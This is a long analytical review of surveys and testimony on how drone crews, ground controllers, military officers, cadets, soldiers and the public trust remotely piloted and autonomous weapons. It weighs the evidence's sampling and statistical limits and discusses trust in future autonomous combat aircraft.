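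Nobody told Lee that they regretted a particular strike. He suggested this might be partly because pilots can refuse a shot, and crews can abort an attack while the missile is in the air if a civilian enters the area. This is one of the few points in his work that bear directly on autonomy. If he is right, being able to change their minds helps crews live with what they do, and a weapon that finishes the attack by itself would take away some of that ability.

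One of Lee's interviewees, Josh, described a refusal that is harder to reproduce in software than most of Chapa's cases. *Inside Britain's Reaper Force* (Chapa, 2018), a review of Lee's book, retells it. An armed man came out of a compound as friendly troops approached, in an area where the Taliban had been attacking them for days. Josh said that on a "tick-box" view the man met the criteria for a strike, and the crew had every approval it needed. But small details were wrong, and the pilot concluded that the man was a farmer. The ground controller told the pilot that "brothers" would die because of him, but he still refused. He was entitled to do so because a controller's clearance permits a strike but does not order one.

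A program that applied the same criteria would have approved the attack. Recognition software can learn from details that nobody has written down, but it needs many examples in which someone later established who was a farmer and who was a fighter. People seldom investigate a strike that never happened, so the cases from which a program could learn Josh's kind of restraint are the least likely to be on record.

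Sometimes the crew wants to fire and the commander wants to wait. In another of Lee's accounts, enemy snipers fired at British troops through a hole in a wall and then went back into a building. The rules required the crew to see hostile activity before attacking, and that identification lapsed each time the snipers went inside. The crew practically begged for permission to fire. The ground commander refused, and a British soldier was shot and wounded. The pilot said he had never come closer to firing without clearance.

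This fits Campo's finding that danger to friendly troops produces some of the strongest reactions. Emotional involvement may make a crew look more carefully at a man who could be a farmer, but it can also make the crew impatient with a rule that protects him. Crews can also be wrong. In 2011 a British Reaper crew attacked a vehicle it believed was full of explosives and unintentionally killed four civilians. Lee's book includes an account by one of those involved. As Chapa warns, Lee asked for people's most memorable experiences, so we can't use the book to judge whether restraint is more common than error.

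### How far the testimony stretches

For *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019), Natalia Jevglevskaja and Jai Galliott of the University of New South Wales reviewed memoirs, opinion pieces, press interviews and documentaries, almost all American or British, to find out what drone crews as a group had said about their work. Secrecy rules keep most crews silent, and the researchers found only three book-length accounts, one of them by an intelligence specialist who had never been a drone pilot.

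Jevglevskaja and Galliott concluded that published testimony can support almost any claim about drone crews, and often its opposite, so they warn against treating a few public accounts as the experience of everyone who does the job. None of Campo's 111 interviewees thought their work was comparable to a video game, but one operator in a documentary accepted the comparison and said it was like playing the same level every day for four years. Some crew members grew attached to the people they watched, while others said they felt nothing for the enemy and had a duty to perform.

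They don't fully follow their own advice when they discuss autonomy. Galliott had argued elsewhere that military personnel will accept more sophisticated weapons only as long as they can still influence what happens. The article claims that crews' testimony strongly supports this, but its evidence is that crews were proud of their effect on the battlefield. A pilot proud of protecting troops might welcome a machine that protects them better. Capt. Kristi's remarks at Creech are closer to Galliott's point, but she was only one pilot.

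Veterans of the Predator and Reaper know a great deal about bad controls and human error, but they had no experience of software that selects targets, so their views on it would have been predictions. They told the public that their aircraft were far from autonomous, and Jevglevskaja and Galliott give examples of how much the crews had to do. On one set of controls, the trigger was so close to the engine shutdown switch that crews covered the switch with Velcro.

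Bolster's master's thesis at the University of Tennessee, *The Digital Face of Airpower* (2023), covers both drone crews and artificial intelligence, but its list of sources contains no interviews with drone operators about AI. Bolster was a pilot of KC-10 refuelling aircraft. He relied on Lee's published work and on Wayne Phelps's book about remote killing, which includes a survey of 254 American crew members about trauma. He mentions talking to drone operators himself, but reports only how long they spent on combat duty.

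Bolster concludes that people must remain at several points in the kill chain because moral judgement depends on emotion. Crew testimony shows that crews feel such emotion, but not that it leads to better decisions, and in the case of the snipers behind the wall it might have led a pilot to break the rules. Bolster's thesis also shows how stories change in retelling. Lee described Jake to Brookman-Byrne as a sensor operator who never managed another strike. In Bolster's version, taken from a different interview with Lee, Jake is a pilot who later saw the atrocities of Islamic State and decided that killing its fighters was worth the strain.

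### Pilots as parents of a machine

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, by Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), does cover autonomy. The researchers interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning they followed a list of topics but left room for further questions. The researchers then sorted the answers into recurring themes.

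The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and would not necessarily trust it less if it did something unethical. This makes some sense if the pilot expects mistakes and supervises the machine closely, because the pilot is then partly to blame and had not been relying on the machine's judgement.

The pilots' attitude changed once they felt that the machine had matured. If it then acted unethically, they would probably lose trust in it. Before trusting it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, and they would expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. They also worried that they would not be able to understand its processing. Lopez and colleagues point out a tension between the two ways the pilots imagined the machine, as a child that can't carry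 moral responsibility and as an advanced machine whose reasoning may be too complex to follow.

The comparison with a child has a practical weakness. A parent can usually tell when a child is ready for more responsibility, and the child's abilities don't disappear overnight, but a pilot might decide that a machine had matured after months of good performance in conditions that happened to be easy. Forgiving a mistake is reasonable only if the machine learns from it. A message that the machine is improving is weak evidence of this, because a programmer can make it display one after every error.

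A related experiment suggests that such messages may not work. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, participants worked on a team task with a simulated machine teammate that behaved unethically and then apologised or denied it. Neither response repaired their trust, although they still thought they could rely on the machine to perform tasks. Nobody's life was at stake in the simulation, so the results may not apply to pilots in combat.

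Jevglevskaja and Galliott's warning applies especially to a group of 14. The interviews can show that some Air Force pilots think of an autonomous teammate this way, but not how many do. "Air Force pilots" is also a broad category, so the answers can't be taken as the opinion of drone crews.

### The jets that fighter pilots would direct

Fighter pilots may soon have to make such judgements about real machines. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded the first production contracts for collaborative combat aircraft to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and Anduril for the FQ-44A, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports that the two types first flew only in August and October 2025.

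In June the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 of the jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. By September it wanted at least 500 of them by 2032, as well as 500 new drones to replace the Reaper, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

The software is less settled than the aircraft. Both prototypes have flown with autonomy programs, but the Air Force is still choosing a main software supplier for the production jets. It has a pool of six companies, three of which are in the first of two six-month contests, and it plans to name the main supplier by summer 2027. Browne and colleagues had warned against this order of events.

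Pilots may have some influence on the choice of software. Military Times reported that the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a company's software provides a combat capability that fits "warfighter needs and feedback".

The Air Force also wants to be able to move software between aircraft and change suppliers. This protects it from depending on one company but makes the parental view of trust harder to apply. A pilot who has come to regard a jet as mature could find it running a different program a year later, and the jet's good record would be weak evidence of how the new program will behave.

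Someone directing several jets would also have to decide whether one jet's mistake is a reason to distrust the others. Psychologists use the term "pull-down effect" for when one unreliable machine lowers trust in a whole group, and PsyPost's report on fighter pilots and drone swarms describes a simulator study of it. This loss of trust may be unwarranted if the other jets run different software, but the pilot would have good reason to doubt all of them if they run the same program.

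## The survey of ground controllers and the drone crews' reply

Ground controllers relied on armed drones in combat for years before fighter pilots had uncrewed jets to direct, and controllers are close enough to the target that a mistake could kill them. In 2014 Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, then doctoral students at George Washington University, began asking American controllers whether they would rather have a drone or a crewed aircraft overhead. They reported their main result in December 2017 in a Foreign Affairs article, "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones". In April 2018 nine authors, most of them drone pilots, published a rebuttal.

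### What the controllers preferred

Schneider and Macdonald looked for respondents at bases from Camp Pendleton in California to Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and through veterans' groups, controllers' social media sites and special operations units (*Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, 2016). They used a snowball sample, in which people who have answered put the researchers in touch with others. By early 2015 about 450 controllers and joint fires observers (the American term for forward observers) from all the services had taken part.

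Respondents chose between a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the danger to the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission and civilians. According to the Foreign Affairs article, almost 90 percent preferred the crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. When both the aircrew and the troops were in great danger, 63 percent preferred it.

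In interviews, controllers said they wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", someone flying low enough to be in danger too. But the preference for a crewed aircraft was much weaker when the aircrew was at risk. This suggests that shared danger was not the main reason for their answers, and that many respondents were reluctant to endanger a pilot for their own reassurance. The two scenarios may have differed in other ways, though, such as how close the enemy was.

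Respondents could also add comments, and more than 100 of the comments named a particular aircraft. Of these, 48 percent named the A-10, a slow jet with a large cannon, built to support ground troops. Another 13 percent named the AC-130, a heavily armed transport plane, and only 9 percent named the F-16 fighter. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2017) also reports 9 percent for armed drones, although it wrongly describes the comments as a vote. If that figure is right, commenters named drones as often as the F-16, a popular fighter with a pilot on board.

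This makes the main result harder to interpret. One controller told the researchers that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform", meaning an A-10 pilot who trains only to support troops. A respondent who chose "crewed aircraft" may have been picturing such a pilot. The same respondent might have chosen the drone over an F-15 whose pilot had spent the year practising air combat.

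Macdonald and Schneider tried to separate opinions of the aircraft from opinions about having a pilot on board by asking interviewees whether they would prefer ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot inside. The interviewees chose the single crewed aircraft. Both options have the same cannon and armour, but the remote pilots would presumably still see the ground through cameras and control the aircraft with a delay. A controller could therefore choose the crewed A-10 because he expected it to perform better, without valuing the pilot's presence for its own sake.

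### Whether experience changes the answer

Jon Askonas, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Colby Howard, who had controlled both drones and crewed aircraft in Iraq, suspected that most respondents didn't know drones well enough to judge them. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), they compared the preference about the ten A-10s to that of a cavalryman in 1913, who might have preferred one horse to ten motor cars. They wrote that few controllers outside special operations could have worked with armed drones before about 2010, and that the Marines still had no armed drones of their own to train with.

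Macdonald and Schneider replied in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), where they examined when confidence in a drone becomes trust, meaning the willingness to use it. They found that neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having controlled an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference to respondents' preferences.

They then compared respondents by how much of their work had been with drones. Those above the average of 20 percent preferred drones slightly more often than the rest, but the difference was not significant (p = .308). A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the groups do not really differ, and researchers usually want it below .05.

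Contact with the crews came closer to having a statistically significant effect. Controllers had met the crew of a crewed aircraft in person before 12 percent of their missions, and a drone crew before 6 percent. They had spoken by telephone with the crew of a crewed aircraft before 30 percent, and with a drone crew before 13 percent. Preferring drones was twice as common among controllers with more contact than average, as was having no preference, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = .1146).

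These results do not rule out an effect of experience or contact. If 100 of the 450 respondents had above-average contact, and such contact doubled the share of controllers who prefer a drone from 5 to 10 percent, a survey of this size would miss the effect more than half the time. The snowball sample makes a miss even more likely, because colleagues who recommend one another tend to think alike, so their 450 answers contain less information than 450 independent ones.

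The results do not prove Askonas and Howard right, either. Controllers who already like drones may make more effort to call drone crews, so their preference could explain the contact. Even if experience does help, the rise that Macdonald and Schneider found is slight, and most experienced controllers would still prefer a pilot overhead.

Askonas and Howard also argued that controllers had misjudged the danger of friendly fire. They found one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. They admitted that the comparison was inexact because crewed aircraft flew more of the missions. If drones made 7 percent of the strikes, roughly their share in 2015, and crewed aircraft caused 24 incidents, then crewed aircraft had less than twice as many incidents per strike as drones. With only one drone incident, chance could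 easily explain a gap of that size.

Askonas and Howard were more convincing about the pilot's own safety. One interviewee had said that frightened pilots won't come, and the two replied that a remote pilot has no such reason to stay away. But the wish for a brave pilot was common in those years. MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014) quotes two writers who appreciated the work of drone teams but "never once prayed that they be brave". The writers' complaint was about what soldiers owe one another, so a better record of hitting targets would not necessarily have changed their minds.

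Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had studied where controllers' perceptions came from, not whether those perceptions were accurate. They also denied having recommended that pilots risk their lives to reassure troops. This reply is fair but incomplete, because in Foreign Affairs they had urged policymakers to "reexamine their apparent commitment to an unmanned future". Perceptions alone are not enough to support that advice, because if controllers were mistaken about drones, the military could train them with drone crews for much less than it costs to keep crewed aircraft.

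Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted part of the criticism of drones but not the advice. In CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), he agreed that drone pilots see the battlefield as if through a "soda straw". Their video is sharp but narrow, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around and take in a confused firefight much faster. There was no easy way to send a remote pilot that much information. He still thought better drones could solve many of the controllers' problems, whereas Macdonald and Schneider had written that they would not.

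The ten A-10s are their best evidence against Scharre, but it's weak because the pilot of a remote A-10 still has a narrower view than a pilot overhead. A fairer test would offer controllers a drone that gives its pilot the same view. If the controllers still refused it, Scharre would be wrong about them.

### The drone crews' reply

Nine people wrote the rebuttal, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), including Byrnes, who wrote *Nightfall*, and Chapa, whose interviews with Reaper crews came a year later. Together they reported about ten thousand flight hours and hundreds of controller-directed attacks. They could not reconcile the survey with the controllers they knew.

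The drone crews' main evidence was that controllers kept using drones. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's strikes. In Sirte, Libya, over 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning friendly forces were close enough to be at significant risk of injury. Some missiles landed within 25 metres of them. A danger-close strike needs the ground commander's explicit permission.

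This is a strong reply by the survey's own definition of trust, because someone who asks for a missile 25 metres from friendly troops is willing to use the aircraft that fires it. But the scenarios asked respondents which of two aircraft they preferred, and a controller who prefers one can be willing to use both. The title "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones" therefore claims more than the answers support. Still, the Sirte figure doesn't contradict the 90 percent result. It is a share of the Reapers' strikes, so it doesn't show which aircraft made most of the danger-close strikes or which the controllers would have picked, given a choice.

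A controller who strongly prefers crewed aircraft may still use drones more often if drones are more often available. Suppose he would choose a crewed aircraft nine times out of ten when he has both, but a Reaper is overhead in all of his firefights and a crewed aircraft in only a third. He will use the Reaper in the two-thirds of firefights without a crewed aircraft and in a tenth of the rest, or 70 percent altogether.

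Anderson and colleagues recognized this problem. They argued that if controllers merely put up with drones, the drones' share of strikes should have levelled off or fallen as more fighters arrived, but it grew from about 7 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2016. They also explained, however, that the fighting had moved into cities. The smallest bombs a fighter usually carried could kill everyone in an alley, whereas the drones' Hellfire missiles had a small warhead. The growth may therefore reflect the change in targets more than controllers' trust in drones, and it is compatible with controllers wanting a crewed aircraft that could fire something equally small.

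Drones flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region but made less than a tenth of its strikes, which is not safe evidence against them either, because drones spend most of their time watching. Even before 2014, Air Force Predators and Reapers released fewer than four weapons per hundred sorties, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone (2020), a research centre at Bard College. Drones also played some part in 50,301 of 61,723 strikes, by the nine authors' count, often by finding a target for another aircraft to attack. Controllers evidently relied on drone crews to search for and identify targets, whichever aircraft then fired.

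Scarcity is less of a problem for some of the testimony in the rebuttal. Marines who had fought in Afghanistan with Reapers overhead came home and lobbied for Reapers of their own. They chose to do this freely, so it is good evidence that they trusted Reapers, though not that they preferred them to jets. But Anderson and colleagues chose which marines to quote, and marines who had been disappointed with Reapers would have had less reason to lobby.

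### The observers and the sample

Anderson and colleagues were right that observers are not authorized to control an air attack, and that the survey was wrong to describe both groups as calling in air strikes. The survey included some people who had never directed aircraft, which weakens it as a poll of those who do. But observers' views on who should be overhead are still useful, because they are on the ground too and controllers sometimes rely on them for targeting information, as Wilson, Hopson and colleagues note in *JTAC/JFO Team Training Effectiveness in a Simulation-based Environment* (2017).

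The observers cannot account for the 90 percent result. Even if they made up half the sample and all chose the crewed aircraft, 80 percent of the controllers must have chosen it too. The 63 percent result is less secure, since on the same assumptions only 26 percent of the controllers would have preferred the crewed aircraft.

The sample had another weakness. Macdonald and Schneider left pilots out because pilots' jobs depend on what the military buys. But about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft, according to Anderson and colleagues, so they had the same interest.

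The nine also objected to the statistics. Macdonald and Schneider compared averages using a method that assumes a random sample, but theirs was a snowball sample. The nine suggested a regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once. This could separate the effect of experience from that of branch of service, for example, but it would not make the sample representative. The sampling problem is most serious for the individual percentages. The gap between the 90 and 63 percent scenarios is probably more reliable, because both figures come from the same pool of people.

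Most of the people who wrote the rebuttal flew drones, and two edited the Reaper's tactics manual, so their careers and reputations were tied to the aircraft that the survey seemed to criticise. Only Scott Cuomo, a Marine infantry officer, wrote mainly from experience on the ground, where drones had supported his marines. The crews' stake in the aircraft is a reason to give less weight to their claim that controllers trusted them, since a controller who doubted a crew might not have told them, but it doesn't make their strike counts wrong. The group did ask to see the questionnaire and offered to repeat the survey with the instructors who train controllers. That would have been a useful check, although instructors probably know drones better than most controllers do.

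Anderson and colleagues also conceded that poor training, bad radios and an immature force might explain why controllers had once preferred other aircraft. Since 2001, Air Force Predator crews had received less than 4 percent of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews received. If these problems explain the preference, the controllers of 2014 had good reasons for their choice, and their trust may have been reasonably well calibrated.

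The simplest explanation is that both sides were right, but about different years. Macdonald and Schneider called their survey a snapshot, and the fighting in Manbij and Sirte came after it. The nine thought the results might support a title such as "A Time When Some Troops Didn't Prefer Drones". But the strike figures can't confirm that opinion changed; only a second survey with the same scenarios could. The full study, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, appeared in 2019 and used data that were four years old.

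### A distant pilot and a machine

Macdonald and Schneider had presented their results as evidence about trust between humans and machines. In the objection most relevant to autonomy, Anderson and colleagues replied that a controller working with a Reaper is working with a human, just as he is with an F-16. He talks to the Reaper crew by radio as he would to a fighter pilot, and in both cases a person listens, decides and uses a machine to do what he needs. Askonas and Howard had made the same point in January.

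The critics are right about this. Macdonald and Schneider could answer that some controllers found it hard to think of the distant crew as human, and that this affected their choices. That would be a useful finding about prejudice or unfamiliarity, but the controllers still gave no opinion on software that selects targets. They also had few kinds of armed drone to judge from, since America's were all variations on the Predator at the time. The Hoover Institution, describing a 2025 book by Schneider and Macdonald, calls the picture of drone war based on such aircraft out of date.

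Whether troops who distrust a human pilot in Nevada would distrust a machine even more depends on their reasons. A controller who wants a pilot to share his danger would have the same objection to a machine. One who dislikes the satellite delay might object less, because software on board the aircraft can react at once. One who has worked with badly trained crews might prefer a machine that had done well in trials. The survey doesn't show how many controllers had each of these reasons.

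Ways of building trust in a crew may also fail with a machine. A controller can learn from a telephone call before a mission whether the pilot understands the plan, and the near-significant result on contact suggests that such calls may help. During an attack, the controller can hear hesitation in the pilot's voice, and the pilot can ask why the coordinates look wrong, as Captain Andy's crew did. The controller would learn very little from a friendly exchange with software about how it would behave in the next village, and he would have to rely on test results from conditions that may not match his own.

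More familiarity might not help either. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn, Macdonald and Schneider, 2023) found that Americans who knew more about AI were more favourable to self-driving cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not to autonomous weapons. The respondents were members of the public, who are unlikely ever to use such weapons. A controller who had watched one perform well for a year might think differently.

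The rebuttal stresses the difference between drone crews and machines without opposing autonomy. It predicts that an automated combat drone would deal with controllers quite differently from a Reaper, and quotes the defence secretary, James Mattis, who had said that a drone has "someone flying it" and that AI is "fundamentally different". Byrnes could sign it without retracting anything he had written in *Nightfall*, because he wanted people to recognise the pilots of existing drones and also expected machines to replace human pilots in air combat.

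## Surveys of officers, cadets and soldiers on autonomous weapons

A web search found no published survey that asked drone pilots about autonomy in targeting. A longer search might find one, and an air force may have surveyed its crews without publishing the answers. The closest match was *Trust Dynamics in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operations*, an online questionnaire about people's experience of drone autonomy, which was still inviting participants and had no results. The nearest evidence comes from American officers, American and Australian cadets, and American soldiers who tried out armed robots. Unlike the ground controllers, most of these people gave their views on machines that could use force with little or no human control.

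### What changed American officers' trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who now teaches at the US Army War College, ran two survey experiments with officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The armed forces choose many of their future generals and admirals from these students. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) gives early results from one experiment, and *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) gives the full study. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine scenarios, which produced more than 800 ratings.

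The officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The survey randomly varied nine features of the technology and its results: where it operates, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, how many civilians die, how many soldiers it saves, how much it helps the mission, who regulates it and which other country has it. The officers rated their trust from one to five, and Lushenko converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. He defined trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

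| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of "mixed-initiative", which leaves a person some control | −0.09 |
| Civilian deaths | The highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Help to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
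| Place of use, other countries with the technology | Various | No clear effect |

Each number is a difference between two averages, which statisticians call an average marginal component effect. The features varied independently, so scenarios with a fully autonomous system were otherwise similar, on average, to the rest. Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for mixed-initiative systems, so full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Lushenko's margins of error account for the fact that one officer's nine answers tend to be similar.

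The officers trusted manually operated systems less than mixed-initiative ones, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. Lushenko found a larger drop, of 0.12, when full autonomy was combined with strikes. One officer wrote of strike systems with no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy".

That standard is less strict than it sounds. Suppose 100 people are in a market, five of them fighters, and software classifies each person correctly 95 percent of the time. On average, it will flag 4.75 fighters and 4.75 civilians, so half the people flagged will be civilians. A drone pilot would need to know how often a flagged person is a fighter, which depends on the proportion of fighters in the crowd as well as on the software's accuracy.

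Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their average trust score of 0.59 for fully autonomous systems is slightly above neutral. The average covers harmless uses such as relaying radio messages, so it doesn't show that officers trusted machines to kill. It also includes scenarios with very high civilian death tolls, which would have lowered it.

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust more than three times as much as autonomy did. If the two effects can be added together, officers would trust an autonomous weapon that killed almost no civilians more than a supervised one that killed a great many. However, the size of each effect depends on the range of options in the survey. One respondent mentioned a scenario with 1,000 to 2,000 civilian deaths, which would outweigh almost any other factor. The same officer was "willing to accept civilian casualties if it saves at least as many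 US soldiers".

The scenarios also told officers how many civilians had died, so the officers judged each weapon knowing its results. A pilot must decide whether to rely on a weapon before seeing what it does. The survey is therefore better evidence of what officers want from a weapon than of when they would risk using one.

Oversight also affected trust, but there is only weak evidence that international regulation raised it more than American regulation. Average trust was 0.67 and 0.66 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study's scenario is about an army using new technology in battle, so it is more relevant to drone strikes than its title suggests, although Lushenko presents it as evidence about strategic decisions.

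In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers. He reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these helped the mission most. He suggests that this reflects a difference between generations. But the cadets also had less experience and had never been responsible for a strike, so the comparison can't show whether their attitude will last once they command troops.

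### Support without trust

The other experiment, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), measured officers' trust in the technology separately from their support for it, two attitudes that surveys often combine. Each officer read one of five descriptions and then rated both. Four of the descriptions combined a level of decision, tactical or strategic, with a type of oversight, human or machine. The fifth, a baseline, specified neither.

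Officers had the least trust in and support for strategic decisions under machine oversight, with trust 18.8 percent and support 18.3 percent below the baseline. When humans oversaw strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 percent below the baseline. Tactical decisions under machine oversight are the combination closest to a drone that chooses its own targets. Officers supported this combination more than the other three kinds of AI warfare, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it.

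Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they don't like. But an officer may, without inconsistency, doubt that a weapon is reliable and still want the army to have it, because the enemy will have one or because testing might improve it. The officers' other answers fit this explanation, since those who believed that the United States must follow other countries in adopting the technology tended to trust it more.

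The result could matter to drone crews because the officer who approves a weapon is seldom the one who has to use it. A commander could support buying target-selection software that he doesn't trust and then order a pilot to rely on it. But the experiment may have been too small to measure the gap well. If about as many officers took part as in the nine-feature study, only about 20 read each description.

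### Australian cadets and armed robots

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports the largest of these military surveys. In early 2019, more than 800 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy said whether they would deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". Nearly all were between 18 and 24. About 45 percent were in the army, 33 percent in the air force and 22 percent in the navy.

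Respondents considered four machines with increasing independence, the last of which was a fully autonomous weapon. Only 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a machine whose every function was controlled by a human operator. The figure was 6 percent when the machine could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. Support fell to 51.7 percent for the third machine, which could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas.

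Support fell sharply between the second machine and the third, which is the first to make decisions about force. Few cadets objected to a robot that did some of its own work. Capt. Kristi, the pilot at Creech, also treated strikes as a separate question.

The share of cadets who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the fourth machine was 48.2 percent in the army, 50 percent in the air force and 41.9 percent in the navy, or about 47 percent overall when weighted by group size. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would refuse, but there is a majority only if cadets who were unsure count as refusing. Only 13.2 percent said without qualification that they were willing.

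Air force cadets are the most likely of the three groups to fly large drones one day, and they were the most opposed. But with about 270 air force and 180 navy cadets, the eight-point gap between them could be due to chance. The cadets had also spent most of their short careers training together, so a distinct air force view had little time to develop.

Galliott and Wyatt also asked respondents about the reasons for their answers. More than 86 percent called the accuracy of targeting and identification an important risk, and 83 percent said the same of safety. Loss of human control was important to 75.5 percent, but accountability to only 59.4 percent. Between 83 and 89 percent valued the possible benefit of reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, while 26.5 percent valued lower costs. Fewer than 12 percent thought it important to reduce harm to enemy fighters.

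These priorities suggest that better accuracy might win over many of the doubters. But respondents could call as many risks important as they liked, so someone who objects to a machine killing at all may also have ticked "accuracy". Separating the two groups would have required a question about an autonomous weapon that made no more mistakes than a person.

The question about deploying also suits infantry better than drone crews. A platoon commander who works beside an armed robot has to worry that it will shoot his soldiers. A Reaper pilot in Nevada faces no such danger and so might be more willing to use the machine, or might be less willing because the strike would be attributed to the pilot.

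### Soldiers who used the machines

A US Army laboratory tried to measure trust among people with some experience of such weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe work with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events:

- Thirteen soldiers fought a tabletop war game, first without robots and then with the armed drones and four-legged robots that planners expected in 2030 and 2040.
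- Ten watched demonstrations of four kinds of drone.
- Twenty-six used a lethal drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment.
- Eighteen took part in three weeks of mock combat with simulated munitions. Eleven of them belonged to a platoon that trained with a lethal drone and used it.
- Twenty-three tested a robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises.
- In live-fire trials, 18 dropped training rounds from a drone and six others worked with an armed robot.

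The mock combat had the best design for studying how trust changes, because soldiers filled in questionnaires before training, after it, and again after the platoon and company missions. Equipment failures limited the live-fire trials. The drone trial ended when all three drones had broken, and in the robot trial only four of the six soldiers completed a round of practice because the robot malfunctioned.

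In the questionnaire, soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier they rely on in combat. The questions covered avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire, protecting a flank and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision. They are more specific than questions about "robots", but like the ground controllers' survey, they measure a preference rather than willingness to use the machine.

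Mezzacappa and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer alike, to check whether the questions measured one thing. They found four groups. One concerned the mission plan and whether the device worked, another whether it was dangerous or negligent, and a third how it compared with a soldier. They called the fourth odd because it contained positive questions about trust but related to the other groups in the wrong direction.

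The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They analysed answers from 67 soldiers across three events, a small number for this method. The 2025 article doesn't report levels of trust, and the researchers were still analysing their data, so the study can't show whether soldiers trusted the weapons more or less after using them. The study does cast some doubt on simpler surveys, because a single question about trust may combine the same separate judgements without anyone noticing.

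### How the public compares

A survey of the public helps show whether military people have unusual views. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) used a survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted in January 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated, on a scale from one to seven, how appropriate six military uses of AI were.

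The three non-lethal uses were analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

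In all nine countries people found the non-lethal uses more appropriate. The gap was especially wide in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan. Automation made less difference to the non-lethal uses than to the lethal ones, where support was highest for identifying targets, lower for suggesting attacks and lowest for the automatic system. Even so, average support for the automatic system fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The middle of a scale from one to seven is four, though the article gives it as 3.5 in one place.)

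Of the attitudes Jungherr and colleagues tested, the belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support, followed by a willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but it clearly predicted opposition to the automatic weapon. A person who gives "military AI" a low score may therefore be expressing a view of AI in general, and the same could be true of a drone pilot.

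The six uses differed in more than lethality and automation, so the effects of those two factors are harder to isolate than in Lushenko's experiment. For example, the automatic weapon was defensive, while the other lethal uses involved planning attacks. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive autonomous weapon would have met stronger moral opposition.

### Detecting, recommending and firing

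The surveys used different questions and scales, so their percentages and averages can't be compared directly. But each can show whether its respondents' support fell as the machine took over more of a strike.

| Group | Detecting | Recommending | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US war-college officers | Average trust of 0.68 for collecting intelligence | Not a separate feature | Trust 0.07 lower for strikes, and lower with full autonomy |
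| Australian cadets | Covered only by "some preprogrammed functions", with 6 percent unwilling | Not asked | About 47 percent unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon |
| Public in nine countries | Finding targets is the most accepted lethal use | Suggesting attacks is less accepted | Automatic destruction is the least accepted use in every country |

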